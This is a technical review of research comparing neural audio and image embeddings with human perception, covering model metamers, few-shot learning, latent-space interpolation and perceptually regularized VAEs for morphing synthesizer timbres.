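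To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations at a chosen layer for a natural sound. They then started from random noise and adjusted it in small steps until it produced nearly the same activations. Since each layer receives only the output of earlier ones, all later layers also responded in nearly the same way. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of two random natural sounds match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

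In a test of two networks trained to recognize spoken words, twenty people listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle of each from 793 possibilities. They recognized metamers made from the networks' early layers but did much worse with those from later layers, which sounded like noise. For ten image networks, people's recognition fell to near chance at the latest layers, even though they had only 16 categories to choose from. The image networks recognized the metamers as accurately as the natural images.

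Such a network places the noise at a distance of almost 0 from the word, so under Shepard's law it extends the concept to the noise almost with certainty. Similarity ratings of ordinary recordings would not reveal this error because the recordings don't include that noise. Brain data mostly failed to reveal it too. Across 17 versions of the auditory networks, how well people recognized a layer's metamers was unrelated to how well that layer predicted responses throughout the auditory cortex (ρ = −0.06).

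Other networks usually failed to recognize the late-layer metamers too, which suggests that each network ignores its own particular set of differences. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to mislead it, made the metamers easier for people to recognize. Random alterations of the same size did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from noisier training data. Even after adversarial training, people recognized late-layer metamers less well than natural sounds and images.

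A good result on this test means little by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copies its input would pass, since its only metamer is the original. They also note that listeners appear to use statistics averaged over time, although speech metamers made from such statistics are unrecognizable. The style embeddings that best matched timbre ratings consist of time-averaged statistics, so some very strange sounds may be equivalent to a flute in these embeddings. Feather and colleagues did not test instrument notes, however.

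Training a synthesizer to bring its output close to a target embedding resembles the search for metamers, so it could reach the target with a sound that no listener would accept. *MAME* uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, but so far only for images.

### Learning from a few examples

A mismatch could also make a model worse at learning new concepts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths examined this in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to A or to B?" The student uses the answers to place the object in its own space. If ε is the share of such comparisons on which the two disagree, each answer carries

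*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/*C*.

The student needs about 1.9 times as many answers with 10 percent disagreement as with none, and 8.4 times as many with 30 percent. At 50 percent, the answers carry no information. Above 50 percent, learning becomes easier because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation between agreement and learning, with learning worst at 50 percent agreement.

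For timbre, the formula gives a factor of about 7 for LAION-CLAP, which agrees with listeners on 72 percent of triplets, and about 10 for MFCCs, which agree on 69 percent. These figures are only illustrative because the formula treats disagreements as random, whereas a model's errors follow patterns that a learner might discover and correct.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They trained simple classifiers on each model's embeddings, using between 1 and 80 examples of each class. The five models that agreed best with people learned best, the five that agreed least came next, and five with near-average agreement did worst. The pattern was similar for photographs chosen because they fool most image models. With models grouped by one measure of agreement, the group that agreed best classified 60 percent of these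 photographs correctly, the group that agreed least 31 percent and the middle group 10 percent.

This looks like the predicted U, but the theory may not explain its low end. In the theory, learning is worst when a model agrees with people on exactly half of the triplets, and it improves below that point only if the model reverses human judgments. In the experiment, "medium" meant the average alignment of the tested models, so a model could count as low without reversing human judgments. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all models of one type, BEiT, had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples, so the low end may partly reflect a few model designs.

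The relation held after correcting for each model's accuracy on ImageNet, the image collection used to train the models. Agreement explained about 20 percent of the variation in learning from one example. It was a weaker predictor for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images people judged.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths say that alignment is often sufficient, but not necessary, for good learning. Some poorly aligned models learned well, which is solid evidence that alignment is not necessary. The evidence that it is often sufficient is correlational, so something else could improve both alignment and learning. One candidate they mention is training a model to imitate another, which seemed to improve both.

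Researchers have to change alignment to find out whether it helps in itself. Sundaram and colleagues did this by tuning image models on human similarity judgments, which improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

### Brain responses and audio tasks

In November 2025, Pepino and colleagues found a stronger correlation for audio. They compared 36 models with brain scans from two groups of people, one of 8 and one of 20, who listened to the same 165 everyday sounds. They also tested the models on six tasks, including recognizing musical notes, genres, spoken commands and environmental sounds.

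Models that did better on the tasks also predicted brain responses better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 for the two groups. Without four particularly weak models, the correlations fell to 0.73 and 0.72. With representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares raw distances, instead of regression, the correlations among the stronger models were only 0.46 and 0.52. Task performance is thus more closely related to the information that fitting can extract from the embeddings than to the raw distances between them. This makes sense because the tasks also used a small trained network that could reweight the embeddings.

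The study also includes controlled comparisons between versions of one model, EnCodecMAE. Versions trained only on speech matched the brain less well than those trained on music or a mixture of sounds. The match also improved during training, although the training used no brain data. These comparisons suggest that varied training improves the match with the brain, but not that the match improves performance, since varied training could improve both.

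Pepino and colleagues see their results as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which better models converge on a common representation. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that independently trained models share much of their structure, but reject the view that this structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure might instead come from the training algorithms, the human brain or the environment in which people collect data.

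For timbre, a more basic limit is that the brain data are far too coarse in time to follow the attack of a note. The scanner took one measurement every 3.4 seconds, and the analysis reduced the response to each two-second sound to a single value at each location in the brain.

### Very coarse labels

In May 2026, a controlled experiment separated human-like similarity from the ability to make fine distinctions. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of image networks and varied the number of classes each network had to learn. To make the labels, they took embeddings from an existing model, such as CLIP, and found the directions in which the images differed most. They split the images in half along each direction, so three splits gave eight classes.

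Networks trained on eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than otherwise identical networks trained on the usual 1,000, and better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The judgments were the odd-one-out choices from THINGS, which cover 1,854 kinds of object. The eight-class network agreed better with people for 82 percent of these objects. Coarse labels gave better agreement than the 1,000 classes even when the network saw only about 1 percent of the images.

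Since only the labels differed, the labels caused the improvement in agreement. Splitting images by their raw pixels worked poorly, so the kind of label mattered as well as the number of classes. The benefit did not depend on knowledge from CLIP. Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoors or outdoors), and these also beat the 1,000 classes.

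The experiment does not show that the coarsely trained networks are more useful. They learned only broad distinctions, and Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognizing many specific objects requires further learning. People's judgments of such varied objects depend heavily on broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, so a network can score well by separating those groups. Mehta and Bonner also report an advantage within each group, but they compared every object with objects from all groups. A higher score for animals could therefore mean that the network separates dogs from cars more clearly, without placing dogs any better among other animals.

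An audio version of this experiment could train a network to separate a few broad kinds of sound, such as struck, plucked, blown and bowed. This might raise the network's overall agreement with timbre ratings, since the attack is one of the main dimensions listeners use. Finding out whether the network could also identify which wind instrument is closest to an oboe would require a separate test on close neighbours, like the one by Vahidi and colleagues.

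## Interpolating in a latent space, and shaping the space to fit perception

To interpolate between two sounds, software encodes both, picks points on a path between them in the latent space, and decodes each point. Researchers have tried to improve the sounds in between by choosing better paths and by training the latent space to fit perception.

### Straight lines and arcs

Linear interpolation follows a straight line. If *a* and *b* are the two latent points and *t* runs from 0 to 1, the path is

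*z*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*

When a latent space has many dimensions, this line can leave the region in which the decoder was trained. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the example of a space with 100 dimensions, in which each coordinate of a random point follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The point's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 100 squares that average 1, so its distance is about √100, or 10, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

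Each coordinate of the midpoint between two independent points is the average of two independent numbers, which halves its variance. The midpoint's squared distance from the origin is then about 50, so its distance is about 7.1, about four standard deviations below the typical distance. Fewer than one in 100,000 random points lie that close to the origin, so the decoder was trained on almost no data there.

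A Gaussian distribution is densest at its centre, but a space with 100 dimensions has very little volume near that point. A ball of radius 7.1 has less than a trillionth of the volume of a ball of radius 10.

White recommends spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which came from a 1985 method for animating rotations. If θ is the angle between *a* and *b* as seen from the origin, the path is

slerp(*a*, *b*; *t*) = [sin((1 − *t*)θ)/sin θ] *a* + [sin(*t*θ)/sin θ] *b*

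Two independent points in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so at the midpoint slerp gives each a weight of sin 45°/sin 90°, or 0.71, instead of 0.5. The midpoint is then about 10 from the origin, like the endpoints. White shows sequences of generated images whose middle images are weak with linear interpolation and sharper with slerp, but he does not measure the difference.

The spherical midpoint lies in the same direction from the origin as the linear one, but farther out. Slerp can therefore give the decoder points more like those it saw in training, but it still weights both sounds equally at the midpoint, as linear interpolation does. If equal weights produce a sound much closer to a flute than to a trumpet, slerp does nothing specific to correct this.

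The problem is also smaller for similar sounds. If two points are each 10 from the origin and 60 degrees apart, their linear midpoint is 8.7 from the origin, less than two standard deviations below the typical distance.

Struski, Tabor and colleagues (2019), in *Realism Index*, searched for paths that avoid poor outputs. They chose an image generator that produced low-quality pictures near the origin, which they call the soap bubble effect because most random points lie in a thin shell around the origin. They started with a straight line between two points and moved the intermediate points to make the images more realistic while keeping the total change along the path small. They judged realism by the features that an image-recognition network found in each picture. The Gaussian density would not have worked as a measure of realism because it is highest at the origin, where the pictures were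 poor.

### Why a straight path can bend after decoding

Even if the decoder works well everywhere, a straight latent path may not produce a direct change in the sound. Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, *u* and *v*, and the decoder produces sounds with brightness *u* and roughness 1 − *u*² + *v*. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) give a dark sound and a bright sound, both with roughness 0. The point halfway between them, (0, 0), has roughness 1, so a musician moving the slider would hear a smooth sound become rough and then smooth again. The curved path *v* = *u*² − 1 connects the same two points and keeps the roughness at 0 throughout.

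Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, suggest how such bends arise. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Its images from random latent points should have the same mix of features as the training data. If the training photographs include no men with long hair, the generator has to bend its features around the missing combination, because the latent points come from a round Gaussian cloud with no gap for that combination. A collection of instrument sounds has gaps too. If it contains no plucked notes that sustain at full level, a model may bend the directions for attack and sustain in the same way.

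One remedy is to look for the path along which the output changes least in total, as Syrota and colleagues do to make distances comparable between training runs. If *J* is the matrix that records how fast each part of the output changes with each latent coordinate, the length of a path γ is

length = ∫ ‖*J*(γ(*t*)) γ′(*t*)‖ d*t*

In the example above, the straight latent line has a length of 2.96 and the curved path has a length of 2, measured by change in brightness and roughness.

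Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, measured how much shorter such paths could be than straight lines in a VAE with two latent dimensions, trained on four of the handwritten digits. From each of 1,000 random points, they drew a straight line in the direction in which the output changed fastest. The curves they found were on average 10.2 percent shorter than these lines. They chose the directions as a worst case, so the average difference for ordinary lines may be smaller, but their search did not always find the shortest curve.

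The best path also depends on how one measures change. When Michelis and Becker measured it by a digit classifier's outputs instead of by pixels, the path from one digit to another passed through fewer intermediate digits. Finding a shortest path for timbre would require a measure of how different two similar sounds seem to a listener, but the usual audio embeddings match listeners' judgments only moderately.

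Karras and colleagues introduced a score called perceptual path length to compare image generators. They pick two random latent points and a random position *t* on the path between them, then compare the image at that position with the image a tiny step ε farther on:

path length = average of *d*(*G*(*z*(*t*)), *G*(*z*(*t* + ε)))/ε²

*G* is the generator, and ε is 0.0001. *d* is a weighted distance between embeddings from an image-recognition network, with the weights fitted to human similarity judgments. Karras and colleagues average the result over 100,000 samples.

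For small steps, *d* behaves like a squared distance, so the score is an average squared speed. If the image changes by a total of *L* at a steady rate, the score is *L*². If all the change happens in one half of the path, at twice the speed, the score is 2*L*². A low score can therefore mean that the image changes evenly or that the generator's images hardly differ. The score does not measure whether the middle image looks halfway between the ends.

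Karras and colleagues' own generator, StyleGAN, first maps each Gaussian point to an intermediate latent space that does not have to follow a fixed distribution, which lets the network undo some of the bending. On photographs of faces, a version of StyleGAN scored 200.5 in the intermediate space, compared with 412.0 for a traditional generator. Much of the improvement came after they added separate random inputs for details such as the placement of single hairs, without which the score was 446.2.

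The choice of latent space made an even larger difference within a single generator. When Karras and colleagues put a similar mapping network in front of the traditional generator, its path length was 896.2 in the original Gaussian space and 324.5 in the intermediate one. They also noticed that path lengths slowly rose late in training while the images kept improving, so better images do not necessarily come with better interpolation.

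### Codec and diffusion models

These methods date from 2016 to 2021, and their examples are images from GANs and VAEs. Many current audio generators use codecs or diffusion instead, which changes what a musician can interpolate.

A neural codec compresses sound into a series of codes, each standing for one entry in a learned list of vectors. Caillon and colleagues built an early model of this kind alongside their continuous one. It had no smooth path between two sounds, but they could decode every entry, measure its spectral centroid, and play the entries in order of brightness. Many newer codecs use several codes for each moment of sound. The first gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error.

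The codes are only labels, so the average of codes 12 and 40, code 26, may stand for something unrelated to either. A morphing tool can instead combine codes from two sounds, for example by taking the codes that carry rhythm from one and those that carry fine detail from the other. This gives a hybrid, but not a gradual path between the two sounds.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a written description or another recording. A user can interpolate between two samples of the starting noise, between two guiding inputs, or both. White's argument applies directly to the noise, which is Gaussian and has very many dimensions. The plain average of two noise samples has half the normal variance, so it is weaker than the noise the model was trained to start from. Slerp avoids this problem, but correcting the noise's strength does not make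 the resulting sound perceptually intermediate.

### Scoring a morph

*Latent Space Interpolation of Synthesizer Parameters using Timbre-Regularized Auto-Encoders* (Le Vaillant and Dutoit, 2024) takes three criteria for a good morph from earlier work. Correspondence means combining matching parts of the two sounds, such as attack with attack and harmonic with harmonic. Intermediateness means the sounds in between lie between the two originals. Smoothness means each step changes the sound only slightly.

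To score many morphs without listeners, they decode a sequence of sounds and compute 37 acoustic features for each sound, including log attack time, spectral centroid, warmth and depth. They first rescale the features to have comparable spreads. If *a*[*t*] is the value of one feature at step *t* of *T*, and *a*\*[*t*] is the value it would have if it changed in equal steps from start to end, then

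linearity = −√( (1/*T*) Σₜ (*a*[*t*] − *a*\*[*t*])² )

smoothness = −√( (1/(*T* − 2)) Σₜ ((*a*[*t* − 1] − 2*a*[*t*] + *a*[*t* + 1])/(*T* − 1)²)² )

The second sum leaves out the first and last steps. Both scores are at most 0, and 0 is best. Linearity measures how far the feature strays from equal steps, and smoothness measures how abruptly its rate of change varies.

Suppose a feature should take the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but takes 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4 instead. The errors are 0, −1, −2, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6 and average 1.2, so the linearity is −√1.2, or about −1.1. The musician would hear no change in this feature for half of the slider's range, then a sudden jump. The table adds two other sequences for comparison.

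| Values of the feature | Linearity | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | −1.10 | −0.20 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 4 | −0.77 | −0.05 |
| 0, 2, 1, 4, 4 | −0.77 | −0.21 |

The last two sequences have the same linearity because their errors are the same size, but the last one goes back and forth, so its smoothness is four times worse. Smoothness alone can also be misleading. Le Vaillant and Dutoit point out that a morph whose sounds are all silent would still get a medium score.

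Neither score tests correspondence. Suppose a flute recording fades out while a trumpet recording fades in. If the two are equally strong and their amplitudes add, the spectral centroid of the mixture moves in equal steps from the flute's value to the trumpet's. Linearity for that feature is then perfect, but a listener still hears two players. Equal steps in a feature may also sound unequal, because perceived brightness does not follow the centroid exactly.

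Le Vaillant and Dutoit checked the scores against listeners' ratings of synthesizer morphs and found that nearly all correlated with the ratings. The scores are therefore useful for comparing many models, as long as the models don't simply mix the two recordings.

### Adding perception to the training objective

A VAE's encoder turns each sound *x* into a small Gaussian cloud, *q*(*z*|*x*), instead of a single point. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the sound from a random point *z* in that cloud. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

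loss = −E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] + β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term is large when the decoder gives the original sound a low probability, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much the cloud differs from the standard Gaussian *p*(*z*). For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

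The KL divergence from a standard normal distribution is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but 3.8 for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Penalizing it therefore discourages the encoder from giving each sound a narrow distribution far from the others. A larger β, the weight on this penalty, gives a more orderly space but less accurate reconstruction.

Perceptual regularization adds a third term, α*R*, where *R* grows as the latent space departs from human ratings or from computed perceptual features, and α sets the term's weight. Many arrangements of the latent points allow equally good reconstruction, so the new term can in principle favor those that better match perception without making reconstruction much worse.

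Esling, Chemla–Romeu-Santos and Bitton (2018) used human ratings of timbre similarity to shape a latent space in *Bridging audio analysis, perception and synthesis with perceptually-regularized variational timbre spaces*. They put the ratings from five timbre studies on a common scale and kept 11 instruments for which every pair had been rated, giving 11,845 ratings. They used multidimensional scaling to map the instruments by similarity. They then trained a VAE on 2,200 recordings of the instruments, first without and then with an extra loss term that pulls the latent space toward this map.

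In the simplest version, *R* adds up the differences between the latent distances and the distances on the map. A second version draws each target distance at random from the spread of listeners' ratings, so that the model does not treat an uncertain average as exact. A third replaces the single Gaussian *p*(*z*) with a different one for each instrument, centred on that instrument's position on the map, and has no separate penalty.

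| Version | Mean difference between latent and map distances | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| No perceptual regularization | 16.455 | 0.159 |
| Matching the average distances | 0.216 | 0.122 |
| Matching randomly drawn distances | 0.489 | 0.175 |
| A separate Gaussian for each instrument | 0.835 | 0.188 |

Part of the large fall from 16.455 to 0.216 may reflect a change of scale. Two random points in a standard Gaussian cloud with 64 dimensions, the size of this latent space, are about 11 apart, while the ratings run from 0 to 1. Shrinking the latent space would bring its distances closer to those in the map without changing which instruments are neighbours. A rank correlation would have separated the effect of scale from changes in which instruments are close together. Esling and colleagues also measured the match on the instruments whose ratings they had used in training, so we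 cannot tell from these figures whether it extends to other instruments.

Esling and colleagues also tried five new instruments. The piccolo and viola landed near their instrument families, but the guitar and harp had no clear place. Matching the average distances gave the lowest reconstruction error but by far the worst likelihood on new recordings, and they suspect that this version followed the ratings too closely.

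The model also had no access to the attack, the start of a note, on which listeners' ratings depend heavily. It represented each recording by a single moment, which *Generative timbre spaces* (2018), a companion paper, places 200 milliseconds after the note begins. The penalty could still move the piano away from the winds, because the model could distinguish a piano by its sustained spectrum. But the decoder could not learn to produce an attack halfway between a piano's and a flute's.

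The companion paper follows a path from a piccolo note to a French horn note and decodes six points along it. The spectrum changed smoothly, but in a more complex way than a steady shift from one note to the other. The notes also differed in pitch and loudness, so timbre was not the only thing that changed along the path. Surprisingly, regularization made the spectral centroid and spectral width vary across the space in a more complicated pattern. The penalty concerned distances between instruments, and training apparently reduced it by rearranging the space between them. Listeners did not judge the generated sounds in either paper.

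In *Make That Sound More Metallic*, Roche, Hueber and colleagues (2021) wanted sliders for particular qualities of sound. Listeners first described synthesizer sounds in their own words, and the researchers chose eight qualities from these descriptions: the French equivalents of metallic, warm, breathy, vibrating, percussive, resonating, evolving and aggressive. Listeners then rated sounds on each quality. The researchers trained a VAE on a large set of unlabelled sounds, then fine-tuned it on a small rated set with an extra loss term for the ratings.

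A listening test confirmed that the model could change how aggressive or vibrating a sound seemed. The evidence was weaker for the other six qualities, although the model captured some acoustic properties of most of them. The *ARTURIA synthesizer sounds dataset* (2021), which contains the sounds from this work, has 1,233 samples, all at the same pitch. Using a single pitch keeps pitch differences from dominating the latent space, but leaves open whether a slider for "aggressive" would work the same way on a higher note.

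Natsiou, Longo and O'Leary (2023), in *Interpretable Timbre Synthesis using Variational Autoencoders Regularized on Timbre Descriptors*, avoided new listening tests by using spectral centroid and attack time, which a program can compute for any note. They trained on 101,911 notes and added the errors in these two features to the loss. Reconstruction got slightly worse, with mean squared error rising from 0.0432 to 0.0518 and a measure of structural similarity falling from 0.9515 to 0.9414. They report a clearer latent space, in which different kinds of instrument occupy different regions. They show this in a two-dimensional picture, but did not compare the distances with listeners' ratings or test interpolated sounds.

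Le Vaillant and Dutoit used 38 computed features but required only that they rise and fall with certain latent coordinates. For sounds *n* and *m*, a feature *a* and its latent coordinate μ, they penalize the size of

tanh(δ(μₙ − μₘ)) − sign(*a*ₙ − *a*ₘ)

If *n* is brighter than *m*, the sign is 1, and the penalty shrinks as the coordinate for *n* rises above that for *m*. The constant δ sets how far it has to rise. The penalty orders sounds correctly along a coordinate, but does not make the steps between them the right size.

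The extra term still made morphs more even. Averaged over five training runs each, linearity was 3.0 percent worse than with a conventional morphing method when the model used the term, and 6.7 percent worse when it didn't. This is good evidence that regularization can improve the sounds in between, at least by this measure. But the researchers used almost the same features to train the model and to score it, so we should expect some improvement.

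### Tighter groups without straighter paths

*Evaluating Latent Space Structure in Timbre VAEs* (Cameron and Blackwell, 2026) compares three ways of training the same VAE on 1,771 electric guitar notes covering 23 pitches. Each note had passed through an effect associated with one of 19 words, such as "bright", at 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent strength.

One model received only spectrograms. A second also received the word, the strength of the effect and the pitch. The third received spectrograms, the pitch and seven computed features: brightness, depth, hardness, roughness, warmth, sharpness and boominess. Cameron and Blackwell gave the extra information to both the encoder and the decoder, which is called conditioning. Unlike regularization, conditioning adds no term to the loss.

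Higher values are better in every row of the table.

| Measure | Spectrograms only | With words | With perceptual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the words, all pitches together | −0.030 | −0.038 | −0.013 |
| Separation of the words at a single pitch | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Separation of the four strengths within a word | −0.014 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Purity of clusters | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.138 |
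| Compactness of each word's group | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Consistency across pitches | 0.335 | 0.206 | 0.378 |
| Linearity | 0.591 | 0.535 | 0.570 |
| Step consistency | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.875 |

The model with perceptual features had the tightest timbre groups. The average distance between two notes with the same word fell from about 18.0 to 14.9, calculated from the compactness score, which is 1/(1 + average distance). Shrinking the whole latent cloud would also reduce this distance, but the separation scores, which do not depend on its size, improved too. Giving the model words helped much less and made some measures worse. Cameron and Blackwell suggest that two sounds labelled "bright" can differ a lot acoustically, and that separate labels do not represent the states between them.

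The groups still overlap heavily. The silhouette score measures separation by comparing a note's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the groups overlap. All three models score slightly below 0 across all pitches, because notes lie mainly near other notes of similar pitch. Even at a single pitch, the best score is only 0.078. Cameron and Blackwell call the best model's space more pitch-invariant, which is true relative to the other two, but they acknowledge that pitch dominates all three.

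The linearity scores matter most for a slider. They differ from Le Vaillant and Dutoit's measure of the same name, which concerns features of the decoded sounds. Cameron and Blackwell track the latent positions of real notes as the effect rises from 25 to 100 percent. They divide the straight-line distance between the first and last positions by the length of the path through the positions at the two strengths in between. A straight path scores 1. Four unrelated points in a space with many dimensions would score about 0.33, because they would be about equally far apart.

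The perceptual features made the groups tighter, but by this measure they did not make the paths straighter. The model given only spectrograms scored 0.591 and the model with perceptual features scored 0.570, so their paths were about 1.7 and 1.75 times as long as the straight lines between the ends. The difference is too small to show that the features made the paths more crooked, especially with one score per model. A model can tighten a group by pulling all the "bright" notes closer together without putting the 50 percent version between the 25 and 100 percent versions.

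Cameron and Blackwell are more encouraged by the step consistency, which measures whether the three steps from 25 to 100 percent are equally long and is about 0.87 for every model. However, these latent spaces have 128 dimensions, and unrelated points in that many dimensions would be nearly the same distance apart and score above 0.9. Equal steps are therefore weak evidence of an orderly path unless the path is also fairly straight.

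Conditioning also complicates interpolation, because the decoder receives the perceptual features separately and the latent point does not have to encode them. If a musician moved only the latent point from a warm note to a sharp one, the decoder would still use the warmth and sharpness values of the first note. The software would have to interpolate these values too, and Cameron and Blackwell's scores do not cover the sounds this would produce.

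No listeners took part in the study. The four strengths are settings of a guitar effect, and 50 percent may sound much closer to 25 percent than to 75. If so, a perfectly straight path with equal steps would match the effect's control knob, but the musician could still hear most of the change at one end of the slider.

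## Do similarity scores predict which intermediate sounds listeners accept?

A representational alignment score, such as triplet agreement, does not mathematically determine whether listeners will accept the intermediate sounds, or vice versa. The score depends only on where the encoder places a few recorded sounds, while listeners judge what the decoder produces along the path between them.

Suppose two models share an encoder, so every recording has the same embedding in both and their alignment scores are identical. Suppose also that both decoders reproduce a flute note and a trumpet note faithfully, but halfway between the two notes' embeddings, one produces a clean tone and the other produces noise. No test that uses only the recorded sounds can distinguish these models.

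An alignment score can also improve without any change to the intermediate sounds. Suppose a model places a flute at (0, 0), a trumpet at (2, 0) and a clarinet at (0, 3), although listeners hear the flute as closer to the clarinet than to the trumpet. Shrinking the second coordinate to a third of its size moves the clarinet to (0, 1), so the distances now agree with the listeners' judgments. If the decoder is given an extra first step that stretches the coordinate back, every point on a straight path between two sounds still decodes to the same sound as before, so the musician's slider produces the same sounds too.

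Any connection between similarity scores and the intermediate sounds listeners accept must therefore come from how models learn. VAE training gives some reason to expect one, because the decoder learns to reconstruct each training sound from points sampled near its position in the latent space. Where training sounds are dense, the midpoint between two of them is probably in the region sampled for a third. If distances in the latent space match perceived similarity, that third sound should resemble both. But there may be no such sound between a flute and a trumpet, so the argument is weaker for the intermediate sounds musicians need. Testing the argument requires listeners to judge the decoded sounds.

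### Interpolating the settings of a synthesizer

An advantage of Le Vaillant and Dutoit's listening test is that both methods it compares produce sound with the same synthesizer. Their model, SPINVAE-2, is a VAE for Yamaha DX7 presets, each a list of 144 settings. Its encoder turns a preset into a latent point, and its decoder turns a latent point back into a preset, which a software version of the DX7 then plays. They trained the model on 80 percent of about 30,000 presets.

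The usual way to morph between two presets is to move each setting in equal steps from its value in the first preset to its value in the second. This can fail badly, because one setting chooses among 32 ways of connecting the six oscillators. The same oscillator may be heard directly in one preset and only modulate another oscillator in the other, so settings halfway between the two may not work together.

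SPINVAE-2 also learns about sound during training, because a second decoder predicts each preset's spectrogram and a timbre term ties some latent coordinates to computed features. The table shows how much each part helps, using linearity relative to a conventional method of morphing audio. Linearity measures how closely the features follow equal steps.

| Method | Linearity compared with audio morphing |
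|---|---|
| Equal steps in the settings | −34.0% |
| VAE trained on settings alone | −14.0% |
| The same, with the timbre term | −3.6% |
| VAE with the spectrogram decoder | −6.7% |
| VAE with both (SPINVAE-2) | −3.0% |

The timbre term adds more than ten percentage points when the model otherwise has only the settings, but less than four when the model also learns to predict spectrograms. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model any information about sound.

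Twenty-five people took the 15-minute online listening test. The researchers drew 292 pairs of presets and made two seven-step sequences for each pair, one with SPINVAE-2 and one with equal steps in the settings. In one part of the test, listeners compared the two sequences and chose the one that sounded smoother and more natural. They preferred the SPINVAE-2 sequence in 61.6 percent of 167 comparisons and the equal-step sequence in 23.4 percent, and found the two equally good in 15.0 percent. The 14 listeners with the most musical and synthesizer experience preferred the SPINVAE-2 sequence in 69.5 percent of their comparisons and the equal-step sequence in 18.4 percent.

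In the other part, listeners heard one sequence at a time and rated its smoothness and naturalness from 1 to 5. "Very smooth" meant consecutive sounds were always quite similar, and "very natural" meant the sequence developed as the listener might have expected. SPINVAE-2 averaged 3.4 for smoothness and 3.3 for naturalness, compared with 3.0 and 2.8 for equal steps, and both differences were significant. Listeners hardly distinguished between the two qualities, as a single combined dimension explained 87.9 percent of the variation in their ratings.

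The listening test is good evidence that SPINVAE-2 makes better sequences than equal steps in the settings do. It does not show that the timbre term is responsible, because listeners never heard sequences from the model without that term. Le Vaillant and Dutoit also did not compare latent distances with listeners' similarity judgments, so the test cannot show whether closer agreement between the two would have produced better sequences.

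### Which computed features matched the ratings

Le Vaillant and Dutoit computed a linearity score and a smoothness score for each of 37 features, 74 in all, and compared them with the listeners' ratings. All but two of the scores correlated significantly with the ratings. However, with 250 rated sequences, even a correlation of 0.12 is significant, and it explains only about 1.5 percent of the variation in ratings. Le Vaillant and Dutoit plot the correlations on a scale marked up to 0.4 and acknowledge that the correlations may be lower than expected.

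Computed scores for depth, warmth and boominess were the best predictors, along with a measure of how much the spectrum changes during a sound. Log attack time and spectral centroid, the two measures that most often explain timbre spaces, predicted poorly, which Le Vaillant and Dutoit call unexpected.

The result for the centroid is less surprising than it seems, because they tested how much the centroid varies during a sound, not its typical value. They had removed features that correlated above 0.9 with another feature, which is probably why the typical value is missing. Computed brightness, which is closely related to the typical value, did fairly well. In their plot, which appears to run from the strongest predictor to the weakest, brightness comes 12th and 19th of the 74 scores, and the variation of the centroid comes 42nd and 60th.

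The scores for attack time rank 64th and 68th, which is harder to explain. Many pairs of presets may have had similar attacks. If so, attack time would barely change along the sequence, and its scores would be a poor measure of how the sequence sounded.

Le Vaillant and Dutoit attribute the low correlations to disagreement among listeners and to errors in the computed features. For the 29 sequences that at least two people heard, ratings of the same sequence differed by an average of 1.1 points for smoothness and 1.4 for naturalness. Ratings picked at random from 1 to 5 would differ by 1.6 points on average. Disagreement this large would keep any feature from closely predicting one person's rating, although 29 sequences give only a rough estimate of the disagreement.

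However, disagreement among listeners lowers the correlations of all features equally, so it cannot explain why attack time had a weaker correlation than depth. Errors in computing the features could explain it, because some features are harder to compute than others. The researchers saw numerical instabilities in both programs they used.

A smooth sequence can also start from the wrong sound. On a page of further examples, Le Vaillant compares methods on a morph from a preset called "CHIMES" to one called "FUNKEYS". Conventional audio morphing scored much better for smoothness than SPINVAE-2 (−20.3 compared with −38.6, where 0 is best). But its version of the chimes had an MFCC-based distance of 42.3 from the original, compared with 2.7 for SPINVAE-2's version. Earlier studies put the limit for sounding similar at 10 to 15.

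### Guitar sounds

In *A Semantic Timbre Dataset for the Electric Guitar*, Cameron and Blackwell (2026) trained a VAE on spectrograms of guitar notes, without labels, and interpolated in five steps between notes with "fuzz", "shimmer" and "thin" effects. Twenty listeners, 18 with musical training, arranged the interpolated sounds in a triangle with the three original sounds at its corners. The average placements were close to the true order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.879. Without ties, that would mean about 94 percent of pairs were in the right order.

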